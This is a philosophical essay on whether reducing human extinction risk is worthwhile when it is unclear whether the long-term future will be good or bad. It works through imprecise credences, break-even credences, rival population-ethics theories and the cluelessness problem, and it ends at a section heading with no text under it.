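# Reducing extinction risk when it is unclear whether the long-term future will be good or bad: imprecise credences and what they permit

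## What is being asked, and when does doubt about the future's sign matter?

Human extinction could come from an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a technology that doesn't exist yet. Reducing this risk protects people alive today, but many of the philosophers who treat it as a leading moral priority think most of its value lies in the people who could live later. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was a far greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, because the survivors of the smaller war could recover and their descendants could go on for a very long time. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a set of experiments on how people judge extinction, uses a version of this comparison with 80% instead of 99%, which makes the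 recovery more believable.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate the size of the loss. Their main estimate, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds, is that at least 10^24 beings will live in the future in expectation. On that estimate, a project that lowers the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10^-8) is worth 10^16 lives. The same project is worth a million lives if humanity stays on Earth, where they estimate only 10^14 future lives. For comparison, $100 spent on antimalarial bednets saves about 0.025 lives. They calculate that, on the main estimate, every $100 NASA spent on its Spaceguard search for dangerous asteroids did as much good as saving 500 million lives.

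That multiplication needs several moral premises. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, separates three of them: that future lives count as much as present ones, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it, and that one should rank risky options by their expected value. People dispute all three. Even someone who accepts them needs a further assumption to reach the conclusion, which Greaves and MacAskill state openly, that people will on average have "lives of significantly positive welfare". If that average were equally negative, the 10^16 lives would be a loss of the same size. Greaves and MacAskill accept that reducing extinction risk would no longer be a good thing if the continuation of civilisation would be bad in expectation, and they rest their wider case on other ways of helping the far future.

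Parfit was cautious about assuming that the long-term future will be good. Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit wrote that our descendants "might" make the future very good, which is weaker than saying that they will. A long future could also contain factory farming on a larger scale, permanent tyranny, or large numbers of suffering digital minds. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation, but they begin by conceding that a future with humanity may be better or worse than one without it.

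Uncertainty about whether the long-term future will be good does not by itself undermine the standard case for reducing extinction risk. The usual way to act under uncertainty is to settle on a probability that things will go well and work out whether it is high enough. But perhaps nobody can justify a single probability that the future will be good. The evidence may support only a range, in which some values make preventing extinction a benefit and others make it a harm. What should someone who cares about the long-run future do then?

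Mogensen uses the phrase "value of the future" to mean how morally desirable it is that humanity continues to exist. To assess this, we compare two possible histories of the world with the same past, one in which humans die out by some date and one in which they survive beyond it. The survivors need not last forever or look much like us. Every being that matters morally counts, including farmed and wild animals and any digital minds. The "sign" of the future is positive if the history with survival is better and negative if it is worse.

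### Credences, and sets of credences

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that the future will be good is as confident of that as of drawing a red ball from a bag where seven of the ten balls are red. To find an option's expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by our credence that it will occur, then add the results. A bet that wins $10 with probability 0.7 and loses $10 with probability 0.3 has an expected value of $7 minus $3, or $4.

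This calculation needs a single probability for each outcome, and sometimes the evidence doesn't seem to support one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of an urn with ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The right credence that the next marble drawn will be red is clearly 1/3, but any credence from 0 to 2/3 that it will be blue fits the evidence. Someone whose state of belief is that whole range, rather than one number in it, has an imprecise credence.

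A set of probability functions, called the credal set (much of the literature calls it a "representor"), represents the whole belief state, not just the range for one proposition. Each function in the set assigns a definite probability to every proposition. In the urn case, the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set, and so does the probability of yellow, but the two add up to 2/3 on every function, so they are never both 2/3. Listing the two ranges separately would lose that fact. Credences about how likely a good future is, and about how good it would be, can also be linked across the set, so one can't in general combine the most hopeful number for each.

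People disagree about whether anyone should have such a state of belief about the far future, and the answer depends on how thin and conflicting the evidence is. Each probability function in the set gives every option an expected value. If the same option has the highest expected value on every function, the imprecision doesn't affect the decision. If the option with the highest expected value differs between functions, expected value alone can't settle which to choose.

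### The break-even credence

A very small model shows when that happens. Let extinction have the value 0. If humanity survives, the future is either good, with value +V, or bad, with value −W, and p is the probability that it is good. V and W measure how much better or worse the future would be than the world humans would leave behind. That world may still contain animals, since, as Mogensen notes, an engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare most other animals.

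If the probability of survival is s, the expected value of the future is

s × [pV − (1 − p)W].

Now suppose a project raises the probability of survival from s to s + d and changes nothing else. Subtracting the old value from the new one leaves

d × [pV − (1 − p)W].

The starting level of risk has dropped out, and since d is positive, the sign of the whole depends on the bracket. The bracket is zero when pV = (1 − p)W, and solving for p gives the break-even credence:

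p = W / (V + W).

Preventing extinction has positive expected value if the credence in a good future is above this figure, and negative expected value if it is below. If a bad future would be exactly as bad as a good one would be good, the break-even credence is one half. People tend to have this special case in mind when they ask whether the future is "more likely than not" to be good. If the bad future is only a tenth as bad as the good one is good (W = V/10), the break-even credence falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. If it is ten times as bad (W = 10V), the break-even credence rises to 10/11, or about 0.91.

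The model's two possible futures can represent everything that could happen over millions of years. Let p be the probability that the future is better than extinction, V the average value of all the futures that are better, and W the average badness of the rest. The formula is then exact, however the values of individual futures are distributed. The model does leave out any effect of the project on how good the surviving future is. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) splits the value of an action into one term for the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe and another for the change in the value of the future if catastrophe doesn't occur. It illustrates the second term with a world government that cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but makes all later civilisation 5% less valuable. The gain is 1% of the value of the future and the loss is 5%, so the project does net harm even if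 the future is certain to be good. The two-future model sets the second term to zero to isolate the effect of survival alone.

Both facts and values give reasons to think that V and W differ. The factual reason is that most of the expected happiness may come from a few unlikely futures that are enormously large and happy. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, makes this point in a footnote to *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) and concludes that the median future is less likely to be positive than the average suggests. If so, V is much larger than W, and survival can be worth having even when the credence that the future will be good is well under one half.

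Values enter through what the group calls an exchange rate, which is how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. It argues that efforts to prevent extinction are positive by a person's own values only if the ratio of happiness to suffering they expect is greater than their exchange rate. *Descriptive population ethics and its relevance for cause* gives the example of someone who expects a thousand times as much good as bad in the future and holds that reducing bads is a hundred times as important as increasing goods. For that person, survival is still worthwhile by a factor of ten. Someone with the same forecast who weighs bads ten thousand times as heavily should reach the opposite conclusion. Lay people, too, weigh the two unequally. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021) surveyed 4,374 of them and found that, on average, they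 thought it takes more happy people to outweigh a given number of unhappy ones. A heavier weight on suffering raises W. It can also lower p, because some futures that mix great happiness with serious suffering then count as bad rather than good, so two people who agree on every prediction can still have different values of p.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, built a model to study aversion to risk, but it also shows how far the break-even credence can move from one half. The model has four possible futures: a long happy one worth 10^19 units, with a probability of one in 100,000; a mediocre one worth 10^11, with a probability of about 99%; near-term extinction, worth 10^4, with a probability of one in a hundred; and a long miserable one worth −10^19, with a probability of one in ten million. A project that lowers the probability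 of extinction by one in 100,000, and spreads that probability over the other three futures in proportion to their probabilities, adds about a billion units of expected value.

The break-even credence that survival would turn out better than extinction is about 0.99999, even though the best and worst futures here are equal and opposite in value. Nearly all the futures better than extinction are mediocre, which lowers their average value to roughly 10^14, while the average bad future has a value of −10^19. Pettigrew's probabilities exceed this threshold because he assigns misery a very low probability. But a person who accepted his values and was 99.99% sure that survival would turn out better than extinction would have to conclude that preventing extinction does harm in expectation. The mediocre future hardly affects the total expected value, whose sign depends on whether the long happy future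 is more likely than the long miserable one, and both probabilities are tiny.

So a range of credences that straddles one half doesn't settle anything by itself. The following figures show how a project with d = 0.01 and V = 1 changes expected value for someone whose credence in a good future ranges from 0.4 to 0.7.

| Badness of a bad future | Break-even credence | Change at p = 0.4 | Change at p = 0.7 |
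|---|---|---|---|
| W = V/10 | 0.09 | +0.0034 | +0.0067 |
| W = V | 0.50 | −0.002 | +0.004 |
| W = 10V | 0.91 | −0.056 | −0.023 |

In the top row the project is worthwhile across the whole range, and in the bottom row it is harmful across the whole range, although the person is just as unsure whether the future will be good. The uncertainty about p leaves the sign of the project open only in the middle row. The sign can also be open when the probability is precise. Someone may have a single credence of 0.9 in a good future but be unable to say whether a bad one would be as bad as the good one is good, or twenty times worse. The bracket then runs from 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 to 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. The sign is open whenever the expected values in the credal set fall on both sides of zero, and a spread in the probabilities is only one possible cause.

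### Four verdicts

The middle row of the table is our running example. Humanity has a 0.80 probability of surviving the dangerous period ahead, and a foundation can raise it to 0.81. A good future would be as good as a bad one would be bad (V = W = 1), and the credence in a good future is a range from 0.4 to 0.7. The change in expected value therefore runs from −0.002 to +0.004. For simplicity, we assume that the foundation's only alternative is to leave its money idle, and that only the value of the outcomes matters to the choice.

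One might conclude that funding the project is **required**, **forbidden**, or **permissible but not required**, or that the matter is **indeterminate**. If funding is permissible but not required, the foundation makes no mistake either way. If the matter is indeterminate, there is no fact about whether the foundation must fund the project. With a single credence, funding is required above the break-even point, forbidden below it, and optional exactly at it. A range of credences wholly above or below the point gives the same answer as a single credence there. If the range straddles the point, the answer depends on which rule one adopts for choosing with a set of probabilities, and the proposed rules disagree.

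"Permissible but not required" and "indeterminate" are competing verdicts, though they are easy to confuse. Greaves and MacAskill, discussing what imprecise credences would do to their own thesis, mention the possibility of evaluating it on each function in the set separately and then "supervaluating", which means counting a statement as determinately true only if it is true on every function. For the foundation, funding is required at p = 0.7 and forbidden at p = 0.4, so neither verdict is determinately true. "Funding is optional" isn't determinately true either, because it is true only at p = 0.5. On this approach, the foundation can't excuse its inaction by saying that it was free to choose, because that is false on almost every function in the set. Someone who holds that the project is permissible but not required has to say that the disagreement among the functions itself creates the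 freedom, which is a substantive claim that needs an argument.

"Forbidden" here means only that the foundation should not pay to make survival more likely. In that case, an action that lowered the chance of survival would have positive expected value in the model. But the model leaves out rights, duties and any prohibition on killing, which matter in most moral views.

### The people alive now

The sum so far also leaves out the people who would die in the catastrophe itself. Preventing extinction in the next few decades would save their lives whatever happens in the distant future. It seems that this benefit could determine whether the total is positive or negative, since the rest of the sum is so hard to judge.

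Write n for this benefit, measured in units of V, so that a value of n = 0.1 would make the present generation's survival worth a tenth of a good long-run future. It arrives whether the later future is good or bad, so it simply goes into the bracket: d × [pV − (1 − p)W + nV]. With V = W the break-even credence becomes

p = (1 − n) / 2.

About 8 billion people are alive today. If a good future contains 10^24 lives, and a present life counts the same as a future one, then n is 8 × 10^-15, and the break-even credence moves from 0.5 to 0.499999999999996. With only 10^14 future lives, it moves to 0.49996. The present benefit would settle the running example only if it lowered the break-even credence to 0.4, the bottom of the range. That requires n to be at least 0.2, which means a good future of no more than 40 billion lives, about five times the number of people alive today. Someone who expects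 humanity to be short-lived in any case, or who gives much less weight to future people than to present ones, could accept a value of n that high, but nobody who accepts the premises of the standard case could.

The benefit to people alive today does decide the matter in one situation, which *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) works out. If people are wholly ignorant of how the far future will go, the preprint argues, they should give good and bad futures a probability of exactly 50% each. The long-run term is then zero, which leaves only the lives of 8 billion people with about 50 years each to save, or 4 × 10^11 life-years. The preprint applies this to a well-known estimate, in six versions, of the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion on health systems to reduce the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes. Counting only these life-years, the project costs more per life-year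 in five versions than the $100 or so that the best global health charities need. But if the probability of a good future rises from 50% to 50.1%, with 10^16 life-years at stake, the project beats those charities in four of the six versions.

This result usually helps the standard case, which seems to require only very slight optimism, but it applies equally to very slight pessimism. In the two-outcome model, a credence of 50.1% makes the long-run term worth 0.002 × 10^16, or 2 × 10^13 life-years, which is fifty times the benefit to people now alive. At 49.9%, the term is negative by the same amount and counts against the project. The present benefit outweighs the long-run term only for credences between about 49.998% and 50.002%.

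A person with a credence of exactly one half is indifferent about the long-run effects, so any small advantage is enough to produce a preference. A person whose credence is a range from 0.4 to 0.7 is instead undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the standard test: when someone is undecided between two options, making one of them slightly better need not produce a preference. In the running example, a bonus of 0.0001 for funding the project shifts the range of expected changes from between −0.002 and +0.004 to between −0.0019 and +0.0041, which still includes zero. Saving 8 billion lives is an immense good by ordinary measures, but relative to 10^24 future lives it is a far smaller bonus than 0.0001.

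## What reasons are there to expect a good future or a bad one?

At the end of the last book he published in his lifetime, Parfit considered whether the good in future history will outweigh the bad. He leaned towards yes and said that our descendants might make the future very good, though Mogensen calls the discussion brief and inconclusive. Other philosophers are more pessimistic. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people, because coming into existence always harms the person. Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because people torment so many animals and will probably go on doing so.

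May relies mainly on a forecast. If factory farming ended next year, his case would weaken, but Benatar's would not, because it rests on a view about pleasure and pain that applies to any life that contains any suffering. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, separates the two kinds of doubt involved. We are empirically uncertain when we don't know what the future will contain, and morally uncertain when we wouldn't know how to value it even if we knew all the relevant facts.

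### How moral theories value the same future

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. In a 2023 report, Mogensen examines what its main theories imply about human survival. He assumes that a single probability function represents a rational person's beliefs, so the disagreements he finds would remain even if everyone had precise credences.

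An example shows how much the theories disagree. Suppose that if humanity survives, a hundred more people will live, ninety with a lifetime welfare of +5 and ten with −20. A life with welfare below zero is not worth living. If humanity goes extinct, none of these people will exist. We ignore animals for now.

| Theory | What it counts | Survival compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Sum of lifetime welfare: 450 − 200 = +250 | Better |
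| Critical-level utilitarianism, with a level of 3 | Sum after subtracting 3 from each life: 180 − 230 = −50 | Worse |
| Negative utilitarianism | Ill-being only: at least 200 units of it | Worse |
| Procreation asymmetry | Bad lives count against survival, good lives count neither way | Not necessarily worse |
| Perfectionism | Human achievement, separately from welfare | Open until we know what the people achieve |

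On the total view, whether the future is good depends on the welfare figures and on who else would exist. With twenty-five bad lives instead of ten, the sum would be −125. Land vertebrate species have declined in number by an average of 28% in forty years, and if wild animals have lives just worth living, a large human population may displace more welfare than it adds. If their lives are bad, displacing them is a benefit. In about a billion years, the brightening sun will threaten the biosphere, and only human technology could protect it.

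Critical-level utilitarians count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive level. One motive is to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a big enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of excellent ones. But Mogensen points out that a level high enough to avoid this conclusion is probably above the welfare of most wild animals. The world would then be better without most of them, and the human tendency to wipe them out would no longer be much of an objection to humanity. The economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economy run by copied human minds, many of which exist for minutes or hours to do one task. A total utilitarian might think this future very good, but critical-level utilitarianism implies that it would be bad.

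Negative utilitarians rank outcomes by how little ill-being they contain. The classic objection is that they would have to welcome a weapon that killed every human painlessly. But the weapon would leave animals alive, so if surviving humans would eventually relieve a great deal of suffering in nature, negative utilitarians should want humanity to survive.

The procreation asymmetry is the view that adding a life not worth living makes the world worse, while adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen argues that this view doesn't necessarily favour extinction, even though some future people are bound to be miserable and adding happy people doesn't make the world better. His argument compares three worlds. Small contains one person, at welfare 5. Modest adds two people at welfare 1 each. Mixed contains the same three people as Modest, but at 5, −1 and 5. Mixed is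 plausibly better than Modest, because one person gains four units and another loses only two. Small isn't better than Modest, because the lives that Modest adds are worth living. But if Small were better than Mixed, it would also be better than Modest. So Small isn't better than Mixed, even though Mixed adds a life not worth living.

The neutrality of good lives can absorb the badness of bad ones, but it can also absorb good things, such as the value of continuing science or art, which makes it harder to show that survival is desirable. Survival and extinction may then be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equally good.

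A similar argument challenges Benatar's view. He accepts that a life of mild pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. Suppose another life has much more pleasure in its first half and a little pain in its second. Most people would think this life better than the mild one, in which case it can't be worse than never existing. To reject this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that pain at one time can ever be worth accepting for greater happiness at another.

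Perfectionism, which values excellence in things like art, science and politics, doesn't automatically favour survival. On the version Mogensen discusses, there is no negative excellence, so future people can't lower the total. But it is plausible to average excellence across people instead of adding it up, just as a film director's career can be a greater achievement for ending before the weak late films. If our descendants are comfortable and mediocre, they lower the average. They may also have few firsts left to achieve, which matters if the first proof of a theorem is worth more than later ones. Whether this will happen is an empirical question, though it's hard to say what human excellence would mean for beings a million years from now.

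Some philosophers think humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, apart from the welfare of future lives. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction* lists this view among several recent proposals. Others think that inequality is bad in itself and that more people will mean more of it.

Many moral theories give more weight to relieving suffering than to promoting happiness, but Mogensen knows of nobody who holds that promoting happiness is fundamentally more important. So someone who divides their credence among theories will tend to be more pessimistic than a total utilitarian who makes the same forecast. Average utilitarianism is an exception. If the animals that have lived so far had bad lives on average, adding people whose lives are less bad raises the average, so survival could be desirable even if future lives are not worth living.

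### Extrapolating from the world today

Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin their case by imagining that humanity as we know it settles other planets, taking farmed and wild animals along. The human lives in this scenario look fairly good. In a survey cited by Mogensen, about 84% of people called themselves very happy or quite happy. However, people may exaggerate how happy they are, and the worst off may suffer intensely enough to outweigh the majority's contentment. Violence has declined and cooperation has grown, but reported well-being has improved little or not at all recently, and mental health problems have become more common.

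There are three or four farmed land animals and about thirteen farmed fish for each human. Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge that farmed animals' lives are probably bad on average, and they expect factory farming to shrink as moral concern widens and meat substitutes get cheaper. But meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years, while moral concern for animals was supposedly growing. Experts disagree even about how much farmed animals suffer today. One author describes broiler chickens as having the most wretched lives of all farm animals, while two agricultural economists who reviewed their conditions concluded that broiler farms don't cause large-scale suffering.

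Wild animals are the larger problem. For every human, there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders. Many small species produce huge numbers of young, most of which die soon after birth, so it's quite possible that suffering predominates in nature. Nobody knows whether it does, or how much an insect's experience should count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modeled their extrapolated future and found that its expected value was positive if they weighted each being by its number of neurons and negative if they used the square root of that number.

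An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human on the first weighting and a thousandth on the second. *Longtermism and animals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a recent book's estimates of animals' capacity for welfare roughly follow the neuron ratio raised to the power 0.188. On that formula, the same animal counts for about a thirteenth of a human. The largest of these three weights is more than 70,000 times the smallest, and we don't know how to do an experiment that would show which is right. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, argue that anyone who cares about the long-term future should care about it for all sentient beings, which would rule out avoiding the problem by counting only humans.

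We have no current population of digital minds to extrapolate from. People could copy them cheaply and in enormous numbers, so they might make up most of the beings in a large future. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure in animals, because a single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while a single meal rarely matters as much. Designed minds needn't share that history, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz regard the default welfare of a digital worker as unclear. It could be zero if such systems have no experiences.

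### What future people will want

Present conditions may be a poor guide to a civilisation with far more power to get what it wants, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz also ask what future agents will want. They compare those agents' preferences about the world with the preferences we would have after long, careful reflection. The two might agree, be unrelated, or be exactly opposed. If future agents reflect, they will have more time and knowledge than we do, which should bring them closer to those preferences. If their values drift, they will probably end up with unrelated ones, because there are vastly more ways to differ from us than to be our exact opposite. On this argument, large-scale deliberate cruelty is much less likely than large-scale deliberate kindness.

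Indifference is the harder case. People built factory farms to get cheap meat, not to hurt chickens, and a civilisation that used sentient digital workers could cause suffering in the same way on a far larger scale. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge this, but argue that a mind designed for happiness would produce far more welfare than a mind designed for work would produce incidental suffering with the same resources, so a little altruism could outweigh a lot of indifference. They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most views on which welfare matters, though not on the overwhelming majority.

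Even if much of this is right, there are reasons to doubt the conclusion. The values that spread furthest may be those that favour expansion, regardless of the welfare of the beings it creates. More careful reflection might also lead future people to values that we would find appalling if we give great weight to extreme suffering, since a civilisation that survives for a long time is likely to approve of its own survival. Good futures may also be harder to produce than bad ones. If a really good life needs freedom, knowledge, friendship and much else together, while agony alone is enough to make a life bad, then a careless civilisation will produce bad lives by accident more often than good ones. The argument from preferences gives reason to think kindness is more likely than cruelty, but whether the future is good overall depends on how much good is done out of kindness relative to the harm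 done out of indifference, and we have no data on that ratio.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that space might not stay empty if humans go extinct. Another species might evolve on Earth and settle it, or aliens might, and we should expect their values to be further from ours. This gives a pessimist some reason to want humans to survive. Suppose that, if we die out, someone else settles the same region with probability q, and that their settlement would be x times as bad as ours. The expected badness of extinction is then qx times that of survival, so the pessimist should prefer survival only if qx is greater than 1. If q is 10%, their settlement would have to be more than ten times as bad as ours. Estimates of q depend on how rare intelligent life is, and estimates of x depend on the values of species we have never observed.

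### Will later generations correct our mistakes?

The history of slavery and of women's rights suggests that people can recognise and correct moral errors. If that continues, even a future that starts badly might become good. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines a version of this hope based on growing wealth. As people get richer, extra money adds less and less to their private comfort, but its usefulness for moral causes falls more slowly. In a hugely wealthy civilisation, even people with a faint desire to do good might therefore spend nearly everything on it.

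The paper replies that some private desires have no limit. Someone might want to live for as long as possible or own as many galaxies as possible, and if everybody wants to be the richest person alive, they will collectively spend without limit. Moral desires can also be mistaken, and people could spend the wealth of the cosmos on endless temples to a favoured god. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments would change his mind could choose never to hear them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that later generations can't be relied on to stop a bad future, because the people running it would be the least inclined to stop it.

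Doubts like these have led William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, to rank work on "flourishing", meaning how good the future is if we survive, in the same range of priority as work on survival (*Introducing Better Futures*, 2025). He thinks flourishing is the bigger and more neglected problem, though probably harder to make progress on. The underlying reason, given in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, is that humanity is closer to the maximum possible chance of surviving than to the best possible future. One serious moral error could make a civilisation miss most of what it might have achieved, even if it avoided every catastrophe.

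This could happen, for example, if the value of a future is the product of five factors. A civilisation that achieves half of what is possible on each would get 1/32 of the possible value, or about 3%, which is still positive. Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill's co-author, writes in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren or neutral. It could be a world much like ours with all the harm and pain removed.

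If most good futures fall far short of the best one, the effect on the case for preventing extinction depends on how bad the bad futures are. Suppose good futures usually have only 1/32 of the value of the best one. If bad futures shrink in the same proportion, the break-even credence stays at one half. If they are still as bad as the best future is good, it rises to 0.97. If good futures then have a one in ten chance of being close to the best, it falls to 0.89. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against dismissing that chance merely because few possible futures are close to the best. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. Again, we can only guess how many people will aim at the best future and whether they'll recognise it.

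### Smaller catastrophes

A programme that makes a pandemic less likely to kill everyone will usually also make it less likely to kill hundreds of millions. Rozendal argues that this could justify the programme even for people who are unsure whether the future will be good. A disaster that humanity survives could reverse social progress, bring authoritarian governments to power, or lead rival states to develop dangerous technologies in a hurry. On most moral views, these changes would be for the worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such disasters has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction.

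In the running example, at the pessimistic end of the foundation's range, where the credence in a good future is 0.4, a 0.01 reduction in the probability of extinction changes expected value by −0.002. Suppose the project also reduces the probability of a lesser catastrophe by k times as much, and that such a catastrophe would lower the value of the future by L. The extra gain is 0.01 × k × L, which cancels the loss if kL is 0.2. L would then need to be only 0.002, or a five-hundredth of the value of a good future, if k is 100, but a tenth of that value if k is 2.

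Rozendal can't say which of these is closer to the truth. Small disasters are usually much more common than big ones, but civilisation may be so fragile that a shock either does little or causes collapse, in which case the probabilities could be similar. He also thinks we have no good reason to expect a civilisation that recovers from collapse to be much better or worse than ours.

A further difficulty is that L could be negative on the pessimistic probability function. On that function, a large and technologically powerful future is bad on average, so a catastrophe that left humanity poorer and confined to Earth might make the future less bad. I find Rozendal's argument strongest for disasters that damage institutions without slowing technology, since these make the worst futures more likely on almost any view, and weaker for disasters that would set technology back by centuries.

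### Doubt about facts and doubt about values

Moral doubt, like factual doubt, can make it unclear whether the future's expected value is positive or negative. Suppose someone knows that survival would produce the hundred lives in the earlier table, but divides their credence between the total view and the critical-level view. If m is their credence in the total view, the expected moral value is 250m − 50(1 − m), which is positive when m is above 1/6. If the arguments in population ethics support only a range for m, say from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected value is positive for some values in that range and negative for others, even though the person has no doubt about the facts.

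A range of credences seems at least as reasonable for moral theories as for forecasts. We have no past frequencies from which to estimate the chance that a moral theory is correct, and Rozendal notes that every known theory in population ethics has implications that many ethicists find unacceptable. He thinks empirical research is more likely than moral philosophy to reduce our uncertainty, because moral philosophy has tended to branch into more theories over time instead of settling on one.

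The calculation also assumes that a unit of value matters equally on both theories. If a unit on the critical-level view mattered ten times as much, the threshold for m would rise from 1/6 to 2/3, and the whole range would favour extinction. Greaves and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that this kind of problem matters less when populations are huge, because the stakes on the total view grow without limit and overwhelm most of its rivals. Rozendal replies that the stakes also grow without limit on views that give extra weight to bad lives, so these views can overwhelm the total view instead.

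A single credal set can represent doubt about both the facts and morality if each function in it assigns probabilities to combinations of a possible future and a moral theory. Some philosophers would object that moral uncertainty has no bearing on what we ought to do, so only the range of probabilities for the facts matters. But a range isn't the right way to represent every kind of moral difficulty. If the procreation asymmetry is true, survival and extinction may be incomparable even for someone who is certain about both the future and the moral theory, in which case more precise credences would not help them compare the two.

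## Should the evidence be summed up by a range or by one number?

When someone has no idea whether the future will be good, the obvious probability to assign is one half, because any other number would favour one side without a reason. *Axiological Cluelessness*, which recommends one half, collects evidence that the far future may be wholly unpredictable. The International Monetary Fund's main economic forecast looks no more than two years ahead. Some demographers oppose forecasting populations more than about thirty years ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political and economic predictions, found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Estimates of the value of the future, by contrast, often assume that people will have good lives on average for 100 million years or more.

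With a credence of one half, as before, the long-run term is zero and only the lives of people now alive count. For the preprint's $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes, this raises the cost of saving a year of life from $0.125–$5 to about $32–$126, on one model of how often such catastrophes happen.

Those last two figures are too low by a factor of about a hundred. The programme is supposed to cut the risk by 1%, which gives a cost of between about $3,100 and $12,500. The printed figures follow only if the programme removes 99% of the risk. The same error undermines the preprint's claim that a credence of 50.1% would let the programme beat the best health charities in four of six versions. In the fourth-cheapest version, a life-year costs $31 if the future is certain to be good. At 50.1%, good and bad futures cancel except for 0.2%, so the cost is 500 times higher, or about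 $15,600. It falls below $100 only at a credence above about 66%.

That threshold holds for a future of 10^16 life-years, and it falls quickly as the future gets larger. The preprint counts the future's expected value as astronomical if it is worth at least 10^14 lives. With 10^24 future people, the expected value is (2p − 1) × 10^24 lives, which is astronomical if p exceeds one half by at least 5 × 10^-11. The preprint rounds this to a credence of 50.00000001%, and at 49.99999999% the expected harm from survival would be astronomical.

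Nobody can defend the tenth decimal place of a probability about the next million years. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find the later digits silly, and Clifton thinks that anyone who agrees has already accepted some imprecision, so the only remaining dispute is how much. One commenter replied that it would be hard to find a real decision where the difference between 0.5 and 0.50496847 mattered. That is true of rain, but in a future of 10^24 lives, the same difference in the probability of a good outcome is worth about 10^22 lives.

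Using a single number causes this problem only for people whose credence is very close to the break-even point. Someone with a credence of 0.6 can ignore the tenth digit, but they need a reason to choose 0.6 over 0.45, and the conflicting arguments about animals, digital minds and future values don't obviously provide one.

### Lenman's problem

The worry that distant consequences defeat moral judgement is older than the debate about extinction. *The Cluelessness Objection* illustrates it with a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are all permanently in the doctor's position, because we don't know most of the consequences of anything we do. He concluded that consequences can give us little reason to choose one action over another.

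Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) explains why the problem is hard to dismiss. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of you by a few seconds, which slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. You are then partly responsible for everything that child does and for all its descendants. The number of people whose existence depends on your stopping grows with each generation, whereas G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart hoped that the effects of an action would fade with time.

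The good and bad effects cancel out only in part. If 10,000 independent effects each make the world better or worse by one unit, with equal chances, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero. With a million effects, it will be about 800. Totals like these easily outweigh the benefit of one safe crossing. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the lady will turn out for the best.

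We can still compare the expected values of the two actions. Helping the lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and we have no reason to think either more likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the dictator adds nothing to the difference in expected value. The same goes for every other effect of this kind, so the two actions differ in expected value only because helping gets the lady across the road.

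Lenman objected that this reasoning depends on the principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf and that each cover has a single colour. You could split the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a probability of one half, but you could also list ten colours, including red, and give red a probability of one tenth.

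Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. We often rely on restricted versions. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should give heads a probability of one half, and doctors who interpret medical trials usually start from a "flat" prior, which is an assumption of indifference. Nobody has worked out exactly when the principle holds, but helping the old lady looks like a clear case. For each story in which helping her leads to the dictator, there is an exactly matching and equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is no cause for worry.

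*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) instead answers Lenman with a statistical argument that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that we have good reason to adopt strategies based on them. This helps with the kinds of action people have performed many times, but we have no record of the long-run results of saving a species like ours from extinction.

### Why the future's value is a harder case

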